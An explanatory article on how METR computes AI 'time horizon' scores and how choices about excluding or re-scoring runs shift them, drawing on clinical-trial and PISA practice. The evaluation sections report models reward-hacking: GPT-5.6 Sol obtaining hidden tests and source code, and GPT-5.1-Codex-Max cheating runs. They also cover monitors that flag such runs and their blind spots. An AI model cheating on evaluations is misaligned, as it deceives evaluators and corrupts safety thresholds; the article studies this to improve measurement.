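# How to filter benchmark runs when measuring AI progress toward human-level performance

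## How task runs become a score measured against people

In June, METR (2026) published three estimates of how capable OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was. The estimates differed only in how METR counted contested test runs. METR, short for Model Evaluation & Threat Research, measures what AI systems can do on their own, partly to judge whether a model has become dangerous.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and a task run is one attempt by one AI system at one task. After hundreds or thousands of runs, the evaluator publishes a headline score, a single figure for the model. Before calculating it, the evaluator applies exclusion rules, which are stated rules for leaving out some runs, tasks, whole groups of similar tasks, or human attempts used for comparison. For example, an evaluator might drop a run because a server crashed, a task because its scoring code has a bug,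 or a human attempt because the person got bored and quit. These exclusions are all sensible, but any of them can change the score. METR publishes the formula, analysis code and data behind its measure, so outsiders can rerun the analysis with different choices and see how much the score changes.

### Why evaluators measure against people

The simplest headline score is the percentage of tasks a model gets right, but it is only useful for a while. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein described what usually happens to a benchmark. Models do very badly when it appears, and developers improve them until scores reach 100%, or a lower ceiling caused by errors in the tasks. The benchmark then can't distinguish a good model from a better one, so researchers move to a harder benchmark. Percentages on the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable,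 so to compare a model from 2017 with one from 2025, researchers have to rely on their own judgment of how much harder the later test was.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed human working time as the common unit. They define task length as the time a task takes a skilled person, and a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. GPT-2, released in 2019, has a time horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, released in 2025, has one of 110 minutes. No single percentage-scored benchmark had covered both models. They also wanted to avoid a bias in many existing tests, whose makers deliberately pick problems that current models fail. Such tests make models look worse relative to people than they would on ordinary work.

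The time a person needs for a task doesn't fully capture its difficulty. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, pointed out that multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation might each take a couple of minutes for someone who knows how, but far fewer people know how to solve the equation. Rein agreed that the measure misses this and said METR wants to factor expertise out. Models could already answer olympiad mathematics questions but struggled with errands only slightly harder than booking a flight, and Rein thought human time might track something like the number of actions a task requires, though he called this speculative. If he is right, a time horizon measures how well a model can keep a long piece of work on course more than how clever it is.

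A two-hour horizon refers to the time a skilled person new to the project would need for a task, not the time the model spends working. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. People who already know the project can also be much faster than newcomers. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real issues from one of METR's own code repositories, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

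### The three task sets

METR draws its tasks from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, in tasks that take people from a minute to many hours. In one, the solver writes a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from example files, which takes a person 56 minutes. RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) consists of day-long machine-learning research problems. In one, the solver gets a language model with shuffled embeddings (the internal table that turns words into numbers) and must recover as much of the model's performance as possible. SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) consists of single steps that take seconds, such as picking credentials.txt from four file names as the one most likely to contain a password. METR wrote the SWAA tasks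 because early models fail nearly everything longer, and GPT-3 scored zero on the other two sets.

| Task set | Typical human time | Tasks in the 2025 paper | Tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 1 to 30 seconds | 66 | 66 |
| HCAST | 1 minute to about 30 hours | 97 | 157 |
| RE-Bench | 8 hours | 7 | 5 |
| Total | | 170 | 228 |

The right-hand column is the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, which METR (2026) introduced in January. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the definition or human time estimate of another 53. Most of the removals and rewrites involved tasks that had confusing descriptions, had faulty scoring, or were easy for a model to "reward-hack", which means collecting the score without doing the work. So some tasks have already been excluded before any new model is run on the suite.

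Each task also needs a length. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to make timed attempts at the tasks, called human baseline attempts. The task length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is 2 hours 20 minutes. METR prefers the geometric mean because some people take several times longer than others and would dominate an ordinary average. RE-Bench tasks have a fixed length of eight hours because participants had eight hours to do as well as they could. Where METR has no usable human time, its researchers estimate one. Of the 31 tasks in the new suite that last eight hours or more, only 5 have measured human times.

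### From a run to a pass or a fail

A model can't attempt these tasks by itself. It needs a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, runs each command it writes, and returns the output so it can write the next one. The score therefore reflects the model and scaffold together. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in 2025, it measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's own scaffold. With OpenAI's Codex scaffold, on a slightly different set of tasks, the preliminary estimate was under an hour.

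*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current results, describes the rest of the process. Staff first try the model on a small development set, where they choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run every task in the full test set six times independently. Kwa and colleagues used eight runs per task in 2025, though they lost a few to infrastructure faults. Excluding a contested run matters more with six runs, because each one makes up a sixth of the model's result on a task instead of an eighth.

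Every run has a time limit and a limit on tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had 32 million tokens per attempt, METR's largest budget up to then, though its performance improved little beyond 5 million. In METR's plot of horizon against tokens used, a run still unfinished at a given token count is treated as a failure at that point. If a server breaks, however, METR restarts the affected runs and sometimes repairs the task as well. This is reasonable because an outage isn't evidence about the model, but it means people are already deciding which attempts count before there is a score.

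Code in the task environment scores each finished run between 0 and 1. Many tasks return only a 0 or a 1. For the others, METR sets a pass mark meant to represent human performance. In HCAST, it is the target score human participants were trying to reach, and in RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours on the problem. A run that falls just short of the mark counts the same as one that scored 0. Kwa and colleagues also tried keeping the fractional scores, which put the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, at nearly two hours instead of about one. They thought this overstated recent models' abilities, because averaging a score of 0.5 is easier than matching a person half the time.

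The automatic score is provisional. METR searches the runs for cheating, in which the model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method the task forbids. Language models and keyword searches flag some suspicious runs, and staff find others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to re-score them. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the automatic monitor checked 385 HCAST and RE-Bench runs and flagged 27. Reviewers judged 14 of these to be real cheating, and METR changed their scores from pass to fail. Staff also check whether the model had enough tokens. The results go into the statistical analysis only after these checks, usually at least one or two weeks after the work began.

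The analysis includes scores for GPT-2 runs that never took place. GPT-2 can't hold enough text to work inside the scaffold, so Kwa and colleagues gave it zeros on all of HCAST and RE-Bench, reasoning that the far stronger GPT-3 had scored zero there too. Removing the zeros made almost no difference to their other results.

### The formula

At this point each model has a share of passes on each task, and each task has a length. METR fits a curve through these points, separately for each model:

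success probability = σ( β × (log h − log t) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the task length, and h and β are the two fitted numbers. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the task is as long as h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Shorter tasks make the bracket positive, so the probability rises towards 1 as tasks get shorter and falls towards 0 as they get longer, at a rate set by the slope β. The logarithms make every doubling count as an equal step, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight.

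The forum post *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* lists the fits that METR's public code produced on the original task suite. The code uses base-2 logarithms, so one unit is one doubling of task length. OpenAI's o1 has a slope of 0.51 and a horizon of 39 minutes, so the formula gives it about an 82% chance of success on a five-minute task and about 21% on a four-hour one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a steeper slope, 0.70, and a horizon of about an hour. Each doubling of task length cuts its odds of success by half, compared with about 40% for o1.

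The 80% time horizon, the length at which the curve gives four successes in five, comes from the same curve. As METR writes it in a post on its modelling assumptions,

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

with β on the natural-logarithm scale, which means dividing the base-2 slopes above by 0.69. For o1 this works out at about 6 minutes and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 15. At the 50% mark Claude's horizon is one and a half times o1's; at the 80% mark it is two and a half times. Anything that changes the slope will therefore change the 80% figure even where h stays put.

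To find h and β, METR looks for the pair under which the observed passes and failures would have been most likely. Each task contributes a term

w × ( S × log p + (1 − S) × log(1 − p) )

where S is the share of the model's runs that passed, p is the probability from the curve, and w is a weight. The fit maximises the sum of these terms. METR took the general idea from item response theory, the statistics behind many school and aptitude tests, but in standard item response theory the difficulty of each question is itself estimated from everybody's answers. METR fixes difficulty in advance from human time. As a result, re-scoring one model's runs leaves every other model's horizon alone.

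The curve is also based on limited data for long tasks. No task in the suite is longer than about 30 hours, and METR marks any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

### Weights and confidence intervals

Tasks are grouped into families of similar tasks, on which results tend to rise and fall together. In one HCAST family, the tasks are to build crossword puzzles of various sizes, and a model that can build the 3×3 puzzle has a fair chance at the 5×5. The current suite has about 80 families of between 1 and 20 tasks. If every task counted equally, a large family would strongly affect the headline score even though its tasks test nearly the same skill. METR therefore gives each task a weight of one over the square root of its family's size. In a family of 16, each task gets a weight of a quarter, so the family counts as much as four stand-alone tasks, a compromise between counting all 16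 in full and counting the family once.

The score depends heavily on which tasks are in the suite, because tasks of equal length vary widely in how hard they are for a model. METR gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a range that includes its horizon, which was then 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 passed every run on about a third of those tasks, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

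METR expresses this uncertainty with a hierarchical bootstrap, which simulates collecting the data again by resampling the existing data. Each round draws task families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each family and runs within each task in the same way, recomputes the weights, and refits the curve. After thousands of rounds, the spread of the fitted horizons gives the confidence interval. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the 95% interval ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Much of that width comes from the sampling of tasks, which affects all models together, so Kwa and colleagues put more trust in the trend across models than in any single model's horizon.

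The interval does not reflect uncertainty about the exclusions, because every redraw starts from runs METR has already scored and tasks it has already accepted. If reviewers had judged a batch of runs differently, the whole interval would have moved.

### Where exclusions enter

There are four places in this calculation where an evaluator can leave something out: the run, the task, the family and the human attempt.

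Excluding or re-scoring a run changes S for one model on one task. A re-scored run stays in the data as a failure. If a run is excluded, S is calculated from the remaining runs, and if none remain, the task drops out of that model's results.

Removing a task deletes its term from the sum, normally for every model. When METR built SWAA, it cut 71 draft tasks to 66 by dropping those that more than one human participant had failed. Removing a family of tasks deletes a group of related terms. Because families differ in length and subject, this can leave part of the curve with little data.

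Excluding a human attempt changes the task length t but not the AI results, so the task moves along the time axis for every model. METR routinely excludes failed human attempts because it computes task length from successful ones only.

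## What the scoring formula implies when data are removed

Two invented examples show how fitting the curve can turn a modest change in the data into a large change in the time horizon. In the first, the evaluator has to decide how to count runs in which the model cheated. In the second, no runs are in dispute, but the model makes a few more mistakes on very easy tasks. Task lengths are again in base-2 logarithms, but odds use the natural logarithm, ln, because the logistic function uses e.

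### Example one: 18 cheating runs

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 8 hours, with six runs per task. Of the 60 runs, 18 are honest successes, 24 are honest failures, and 18 are cheating runs that the automatic scorer passed. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon h from the success rate p on tasks of length t:

h = t × 2^( ln(p / (1 − p)) / β )

Tasks of a single length can't determine both h and the slope β, so β has to come from somewhere else. METR faced the same problem with benchmarks that publish only an overall percentage. For those, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* set β to 0.6, roughly the average on METR's original task suite. When METR tried this shortcut on its own tasks, the horizons were within a factor of two of those from the full method, and usually within 25%.

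If the evaluator counts cheating as failure, the model has 18 successes and 42 failures, so the odds of success are 0.43. The natural logarithm of 0.43 is −0.85, and dividing by 0.6 gives −1.41. The horizon is therefore 1.41 doublings below 8 hours, or 3.0 hours. The same calculation gives the horizon under the other two rules.

| Cheating runs | Successes / runs | Success rate | ln(odds) | Doublings from 8 hours | 50% horizon |
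|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 18 / 60 | 30% | −0.85 | −1.41 | 3.0 hours |
| Discarded | 18 / 42 | 43% | −0.29 | −0.48 | 5.7 hours |
| Counted as successes | 36 / 60 | 60% | 0.41 | 0.68 | 12.8 hours |

Between the top and bottom rows, the success rate doubles but the horizon more than quadruples. At a slope of 0.6, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by less than half, so the change in odds corresponds to about two doublings. A flatter curve spreads the horizons further apart. They would run from 2.5 to 13.9 hours with o1's slope of 0.51, and from 3.5 to 12.0 hours with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's slope of 0.70.

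If the slope stays fixed, the 80% horizon changes by the same factor as the 50% horizon. Here the 80% horizon ranges from 36 minutes to 2.6 hours, about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which fits the four- to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues measured. A full evaluation would usually show a smaller change because undisputed results on shorter tasks also help constrain the curve, but the slope can then change too.

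### Example two: mistakes on easy tasks

Suppose a different model succeeds on 99% of 5-minute tasks and 75% of 2-hour tasks. These two points determine the curve. The odds of success are 99 to 1 at 5 minutes and 3 to 1 at 2 hours, and their natural logarithms are 4.595 and 1.099. The two lengths are 4.585 doublings apart, so the log odds fall by (4.595 − 1.099) / 4.585, or 0.763, per doubling. To reach even odds, they have to fall by another 1.099, which takes 1.44 more doublings and puts the 50% horizon at about 5.4 hours.

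Now suppose the model solves only 95% of the 5-minute tasks, with no change at 2 hours. The odds on the easy tasks are 19 to 1, the slope drops to 0.403, and the curve needs 2.73 doublings beyond 2 hours to reach even odds. The 50% horizon, which is the model's headline score, more than doubles to about 13.3 hours, even though the model did worse on the 5-minute tasks and no better on the 2-hour tasks.

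If you plot the logarithm of the odds of success against doublings of task length, the curve becomes a straight line. Lowering the left end of this line while the 2-hour result stays fixed makes it flatter, so it reaches even odds at a longer task length. The 80% horizon gets shorter instead. Success at 80% means odds of 4 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 at 2 hours, so this horizon is to the left of the fixed point and falls from about 92 minutes to 73.

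This only happens when the model passes more than half of the longer tasks. If it had passed 25% of the 2-hour tasks, the same extra mistakes would have lowered its 50% horizon from 65 minutes to 51. The strongest models are the most likely to be affected, because they pass many of the longest tasks available and there is little data beyond those tasks to lower the curve.

METR's real fit uses many tasks and doesn't have to pass exactly through any of them, but failures on easy tasks still have a lot of influence. In the likelihood calculation, each failure adds a penalty of −ln(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of success. The penalty is 0.69 when the predicted chance is 50% and 6.9, ten times as much, when it is 99.9%. The fit can reduce the larger penalty by flattening the curve. METR points out that a 90% success rate on tasks predicted at 99.9% can be enough to flatten it, and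 it found the same effect when it changed easy-task failures to successes in real data.

Excluding the 5-minute tasks would remove the problem but leave no data to determine the slope, so it would have to be assumed. If β is set at 0.6, the 75% success rate at 2 hours gives a 50% horizon of 7.1 hours regardless of how the model did on easy tasks, but a different β would give a different horizon. Assuming a common slope has some support. When METR predicted results on task families it had left out of the fit, a single slope shared by all models did better than a separate slope for each.

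### When it is safe to discard runs

The three horizons in example one differ because nobody knows what would have happened in the 18 cheating runs if the model had worked honestly. Let q be the share of them that would have passed. The honest success rate over all 60 runs is then

(18 + 18q) / 60

Discarding the cheating runs gives a success rate of 43%, which is right only if q is also 43%, meaning the discarded runs would have succeeded honestly as often as the rest. If the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, q might be 20%. The honest success rate would then be 36% and the horizon 4.1 hours, so discarding would overstate the model's ability. If the model takes any shortcut it finds, even on tasks it could do properly, q might be 70%. The horizon would then be 8.4 hours, and discarding would understate the model's ability.

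Counting every cheating run as a failure sets q to 0, and counting every one as a success sets it to 1. These two rules bound the honest success rate between 30% and 60%, whatever the value of q. The bounds don't include sampling error, and they assume that reviewers classified the other 42 runs correctly. If some of the 18 successes they classified as honest were also cheating, the lower bound is too high.

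The effect of removing cheating runs also depends on which tasks they came from. If they were all six runs on three of the ten tasks, those tasks would drop out and the 43% would describe only the other seven. If they were spread across tasks, some tasks may keep only one honest run. METR's weights don't depend on the number of runs, so a task with one remaining run counts as much as a similar task with six.

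Statisticians classify missing data by what makes a result go missing:

- **Missing completely at random** means that the chance of losing a run has nothing to do with the model, the task or the result. A power cut is the standard sort of case. Discarding the lost runs makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.
- **Missing at random** is a confusing name for a weaker condition: the chance may depend on things the evaluator recorded, such as task length, but not on the unseen result once those are taken into account. Longer runs have more time to crash, for example. This makes the overall success rate too high, because more of the short tasks survive, but a correctly specified curve already allows for task length.
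- **Missing not at random** means that the chance still depends on the unseen result. Cheating when stuck belongs here, and so does a crash caused by the model's own bad code.

The same event can belong in more than one category. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), which simulated all three patterns for benchmark results, lists safety refusals among the causes of completely random gaps, and questions that trigger a model's safety mechanisms among the causes of gaps that are not random. If a model refuses the chemistry questions it would have got wrong, discarding the refusals raises its score.

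So evaluators need evidence before they treat a technical failure as random. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) provides some. It asked sixteen language models about a set of short cases, and 40 of its 450 runs were missing one model's answer. A temporary fault at one model's provider is a plausible explanation, because the gaps occurred in one continuous stretch of the run order and that model accounted for 38 of them. Without those details, the gaps would look suspicious, since most of them fell on four of the cases. *NAQD Env* (2026) had less evidence. It excluded eight incomplete sets of results left by interrupted restarts, and warned that this did not establish that the interrupted cases were missing at random.

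Evaluators who can't establish why runs are missing can still calculate bounds on the success rate. An appendix to *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) does this for runs in which the model's choice was unreadable. For one model, 23.4% of runs were invalid in one test condition and 5.8% in the other, so the runs weren't missing at random. The appendix therefore counts all invalid runs as failures, then all as successes. In twelve of the comparisons, few runs were invalid, and the difference between conditions was at least 26.9 points even under the least favourable assumption. In another, 38.4% and 30.0% of runs were invalid in the two conditions, and the worst-case difference was only 0.1 points. The distance between the bounds on a success rate equals the share of missing runs, so bounds are most useful when few runs are missing.

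### How clinical trials handle people who break the rules

Medical researchers have argued about a similar problem for decades. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign patients to a drug or a comparison treatment. Some patients then stop taking their pills, switch treatments or drop out of contact. An intention-to-treat analysis counts all patients in their assigned group, whatever they did afterwards. A per-protocol analysis includes only the patients who followed the trial's rules.

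*Addressing Dichotomous Data for Participants Excluded from Trial Analysis*, a guide for people who combine trial results, describes intention-to-treat as adding the rule-breakers to the denominator and their recorded outcomes to the numerator, and per-protocol as leaving them out of both. Applying these definitions literally to example one gives 36 out of 60 for intention-to-treat and 18 out of 42 for per-protocol.

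The Coronary Drug Project, a large heart-disease trial, shows why medical researchers distrust the per-protocol approach. As *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* recounts, five-year mortality was 20.0% among patients assigned the drug clofibrate and 20.9% among those assigned a placebo. About a third of each group had taken less than 80% of their medication, so investigators wondered whether the drug worked for people who actually took it. But patients who took their placebo reliably also survived better than those who didn't. Since the placebo couldn't have caused this, people who follow instructions must differ in other ways that affect their health.

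Other trials have found the same pattern. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* cites an analysis of women taking a placebo, in which those who took less than 80% of it had 1.56 times the death rate of the rest. A model's honest runs may be unrepresentative in a similar way. If it cheats only when a task is going badly, removing the runs where it cheated leaves only those that were going well.

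Excluding patients can change the conclusions of medical research, though usually not by much. *Individual Participant Data (IPD) Meta-analyses of Randomised Controlled Trials* describes a check of 133 cancer trials. In 69%, the original analysis left out between 0.3% and 38% of the randomised patients, often more from the group receiving the new treatment. Restoring about 1,800 patients made little difference in most of the pooled analyses. In one, on chemotherapy for soft tissue sarcoma, the hazard ratio (the death rate with treatment divided by the rate without it) rose from 0.85 to 0.90, which weakened a borderline case for the treatment.

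Intention-to-treat also has critics. The FDA, the US drug regulator, published a draft guideline that questions whether the effect of being assigned a treatment is always what matters most for a decision. In *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, Murray and Hernán (2018) argue that researchers can sometimes adjust for people not taking their pills. Their method gives extra weight to patients who kept taking the medication but resembled those who stopped. This works only if researchers recorded the characteristics that explain both who stops and who dies. An AI evaluator could similarly give extra weight to honest runs that resemble the cheating ones, but would need to have recorded what led the model to cheat.

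Trial statisticians now ask researchers to say exactly what they want to estimate before choosing how to handle these events. *Why estimands are needed to define treatment effects in clinical trials* lists five strategies, and each has a counterpart for cheating runs.

| Strategy in a trial | Counterpart for a cheating run | Result in example one |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy: use the actual outcome, whatever happened | Keep the pass | 60%, 12.8 hours |
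| Composite: make the event part of the outcome | Require a pass without cheating | 30%, 3.0 hours |
| Hypothetical: ask what would have happened without the event | Estimate the result with no chance to cheat | Between 30% and 60% |
| While on treatment: use values up to the event | Score the work done before the cheating | Needs partial scores |
| Principal stratum: include only people who would never have the event | Include only tasks on which the model would never cheat | 43%, if all the cheating was on three tasks |

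Some of the disagreement over cheating is therefore about what to measure. A company that wants to know how often a model will deliver honest work can use the composite figure without knowing q. A safety evaluator who wants to know what the model could do if it tried the task properly needs the hypothetical figure, for which q matters a great deal. The 43% is a reasonable estimate of how the model performs on tasks where it doesn't cheat, but it is easy to mistake for the model's ability on all ten.

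Intention-to-treat analysis works in medical trials because randomisation makes two groups similar, and counting everyone keeps them similar. A time horizon instead measures one model against how long the tasks take people. There are no randomised groups to keep similar, so counting every run doesn't make the result unbiased.

The meaning of intention-to-treat is also unclear for a disputed AI run. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* uses the term for counting invalid runs as failures. Smoking cessation trials do something similar when they assume that people who drop out went back to smoking. But unlike an invalid run, which has no usable result, a cheating run has a recorded pass, and a literal intention-to-treat analysis would keep it.

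Unlike a doctor, who can't return a patient to the start of a trial, an AI evaluator can fix the loophole and restart the model from the same point. This replaces a guess about q with a measurement, as long as the fix doesn't also make the task easier or harder.

### How school tests handle blank answers

Educational testing is a closer mathematical match. PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, long used a statistical model with the same shape as METR's curve. In that model, a pupil whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly (OECD, *PISA 2015 Technical Report*, 2017), just as an AI model has a 50% chance of completing a task as long as its time horizon.

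PISA distinguishes two kinds of blank answer. An omitted question is one the pupil skipped before answering a later one. A not-reached question is part of an unbroken run of blanks at the end, which suggests that the pupil ran out of time or gave up. PISA marks omitted questions wrong. Until 2012 it also marked not-reached questions wrong when estimating a pupil's ability, but in 2015 it began treating them as if the pupil had never been given them.

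Counting unreached questions as wrong gives a pupil who guesses at random in the last minute a higher score, on average, than an equally able pupil who leaves them blank. Leaving those questions out of the score means that slow pupils lose no marks for being slow, which is fine only if the test isn't meant to measure speed. It also assumes that a pupil would have done about as well on them as their ability on the other questions predicts. An evaluator who discards cheating runs makes the same assumption.

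The change seems to have mattered little for country comparisons. FFT Education Datalab's *Is PISA fundamentally flawed because of the scaling methodology used* (2019) describes an independent attempt to reproduce the 2015 results. Its country averages correlated at about 0.99 with the official ones. Changing the treatment of not-reached questions, among other technical choices, made very little difference to how OECD countries compared.

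That is less reassuring for AI evaluation than for comparisons between countries. A country's average covers thousands of pupils, and if a rule lowers every country's score by a similar amount, the countries can still be compared. But a time horizon describes one model and is read as an absolute number of hours, so a shift changes what the number means even if it affects every model equally.

The nearest AI equivalent of a pupil who runs out of time is an agent that uses up its budget. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 19.3% of runs ran out of budget before submitting a solution. But the comparison is imperfect, because each run normally covers one task. The agent has already worked on that task, so its run is more like a half-finished answer than a question the pupil never reached. There is therefore a good case for counting the run as a failure within that budget, as METR does,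 and for publishing the budget alongside the score. A task is "not reached" only if the evaluator stops testing before starting it.

Technical faults can also be concentrated in one country. In the 2015 PISA data, 152 pupils had recorded response times of zero because of technical problems, and 149 of them were in Qatar. The OECD excluded the zeros from its analysis of response times, which seems reasonable, but a single worldwide count would hide their concentration in Qatar.

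### Fixing and reporting the rules in advance

In example one, suppose a safety policy required extra precautions for any model with a horizon above 8 hours. The model would be below the threshold if the evaluator counted cheating runs as failures or discarded them, and well above it if they counted as successes. An evaluator who chooses the rule after seeing these figures is also deciding, perhaps unintentionally, whether the precautions apply. Fixing the rule beforehand prevents this. The rule may still be wrong, but critics can argue about it before they know whom it helps.

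Some recent AI benchmarks have written rules of this kind. *Async-RBench* (2026) plans 600 runs for each agent in each test mode. It scores failed tasks, wrong answers and exhausted budgets under the normal rules, and never excludes or repeats a run because of a low score. If a documented infrastructure fault makes a run impossible to score, the evaluators replace it with a new run that uses the same settings. They never pick the best of several valid attempts or fill in a missing score as zero. If results remain incomplete, they report how many tasks and runs the average includes.

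*M3-BENCH* (2026) does use zeros. It scores the whole episode zero if an agent's actions are missing or invalid, and describes this as a way to keep scoring conservative. The two policies mostly deal with different causes, since ignoring the required format is a failure by the agent and a server crash usually isn't. Zeros are conservative only if the danger is overrating the agent. When an evaluator is trying to rule out a dangerous ability, the danger is underrating the agent, and zeros make that more likely.

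Even a precise rule can affect models unequally. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* excludes extreme outliers, defined as scores whose distance from a trivial solution's score is more than ten times the reference solution's distance. This removed only 7 of 1,647 completed runs on the one task where such outliers occurred, but six of the seven came from the smaller model. The number is too small to matter much here, which readers can see because the removals are broken down by model.

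A practical objection to fixing everything in advance is that models find ways to break tests that nobody predicted. Trial statisticians have the same difficulty. EIWG's *Questions to ICH E9 WG* (2025), a list of queries about the international guideline on trial statistics, reports a view that using everyone's actual outcome covers even unforeseen events, whereas the other strategies require researchers to name each event. For AI evaluation, this suggests having a default rule for any event not named in advance. If reviewers later depart from that rule, they can publish the score under both rules and say which one they chose after seeing the results.

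*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to the main reporting standard for randomised trials, asks researchers to make that distinction between planned and later analyses. It also says they should give the exact reason for an exclusion, because calling something a "protocol deviation" isn't enough to justify it. Benchmark reports should likewise give the exact reason for calling a run "invalid". The 30-item checklist in the accompanying *CONSORT 2025 statement* includes where readers can find the trial's registration, analysis plan, data and code.

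CONSORT's best-known tool, the flow diagram, shows how many people researchers assessed, randomised, treated, followed up and analysed. For each group, it also gives the number lost at each stage and the reasons, separating people who dropped out from people the investigators removed. An AI version would start with the number of planned runs for each model, then show how many crashed, how many the evaluators repeated, how many the reviewers re-scored or excluded and why, and how many went into the headline score.

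*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) comes close. It has a separate rule for each cause of an inconclusive run and reports how many of each system's 882 runs were rerun or excluded. It also reports a review of all 1,910 exchanges between the agents and a simulated user, which found that 11% of the simulated user's decisions were wrong. The paper excludes the affected runs only from the measures that those mistakes made invalid.

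People don't always follow a standard. *A review of reporting of participant recruitment and retention in RCTs*, published in 2009, found a complete flow diagram in only 64 of 133 trials across six major journals. Every trial in *JAMA*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet* had at least a partial diagram, but 22 of the 39 trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* had none.

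## Reviews of transcripts in which the model broke the rules

A flow diagram for a benchmark would need a box for cheating runs. Evaluators decide which runs go in it by reading transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model wrote and which commands it ran. In the 2025 evaluations that reported counts, these decisions changed the headline score modestly at most. In METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, they could change it by a factor of more than twenty.

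### What evaluators call cheating

METR's definition of cheating covers exploiting faulty tests and using forbidden methods. Under this definition, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in one task by obtaining information about the hidden tests. In another task, it obtained hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses a broader definition. The *Background* to its 2025 audit of agent tests counts a solution as cheating if it goes against what the evaluator intended, even if the prompt didn't state the rule or the model didn't understand it. This is because a looked-up answer is no evidence that a model can solve the problem, even if the model didn't understand that looking it up was forbidden.

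The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also counts failed attempts at cheating. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) covers any out-of-scope or rule-breaking action that a model takes as a shortcut to its goal. AISI's cheating rates will therefore tend to be higher than rates that include only successful cheating, so the two aren't directly comparable.

### How reviewers find the runs

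METR's process of flagging runs for human review involves many choices. In a 2025 evaluation of six DeepSeek and Qwen models, METR had OpenAI's o4-mini read each transcript and give it a cheating score from 0 to 10. METR told o4-mini what to look for, such as changes to the tests, and what to ignore, such as approximations the task allows. It also told o4-mini to give a lower score when in doubt. Staff then read the transcripts that scored 8 or more. This saves a lot of reading, but staff don't review borderline cases, such as a transcript that scores 6.

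*Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how CAISI began with "overzealous" reviewer models that flagged far too much. Staff then used the false alarms to tighten the criteria. CAISI also combined the verdicts of several reviewer models and gave them the intended solution to each task. These solutions helped most on hacking challenges, where a clever legitimate answer can look like a shortcut.

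People still need to check the results of either process. If METR had relied on its monitor alone when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it would have failed the model on 13 runs that broke no rules.

It is harder to measure how many cheating runs the monitor missed. When METR tested it on a collection of known cheating runs by other models, it caught 95% of them. At that rate, the 14 confirmed cases would imply a total of about 15, with only one missed. But the collection contained only runs that someone had already caught, so the 95% figure measures how well the monitor recognises familiar kinds of cheating and is weak evidence of how well it would catch new ones.

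### GPT-5.6 Sol

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite before the model's release. It detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with ReAct, a simple scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. METR's summary gives the time horizon under all three treatments, but not the cheating rate or the number of runs involved.

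| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

At 40 hours a week, 71 hours is nearly two weeks of work and 270 hours is nearly seven. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

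That interval is so wide because discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Sol presumably cheated on every usable run of those tasks, as in the version of the invented 60-run example where the cheating fell on three whole tasks. Long tasks show where a strong model starts to fail. Without them, METR has to estimate where the curve crosses 50% from shorter tasks, which a strong model mostly passes. Some bootstrap rounds probably had so few failures on long tasks that the fitted curve stayed above 50% until task lengths reached thousands of hours. The top of the interval is almost 900 times the bottom, compared with 8 times when cheating counts as failure.

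The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, or about 18 months of progress if horizons double every four months. With a slope of 0.6, the odds of success at a given task length would have to rise about sixteenfold to move the horizon that far, as when a success rate goes from 20% to 80%. A smaller rise would be enough if the curve also became flatter, which is quite likely here because turning failures on the longest tasks into passes removes the data that lowers the curve at long task lengths.

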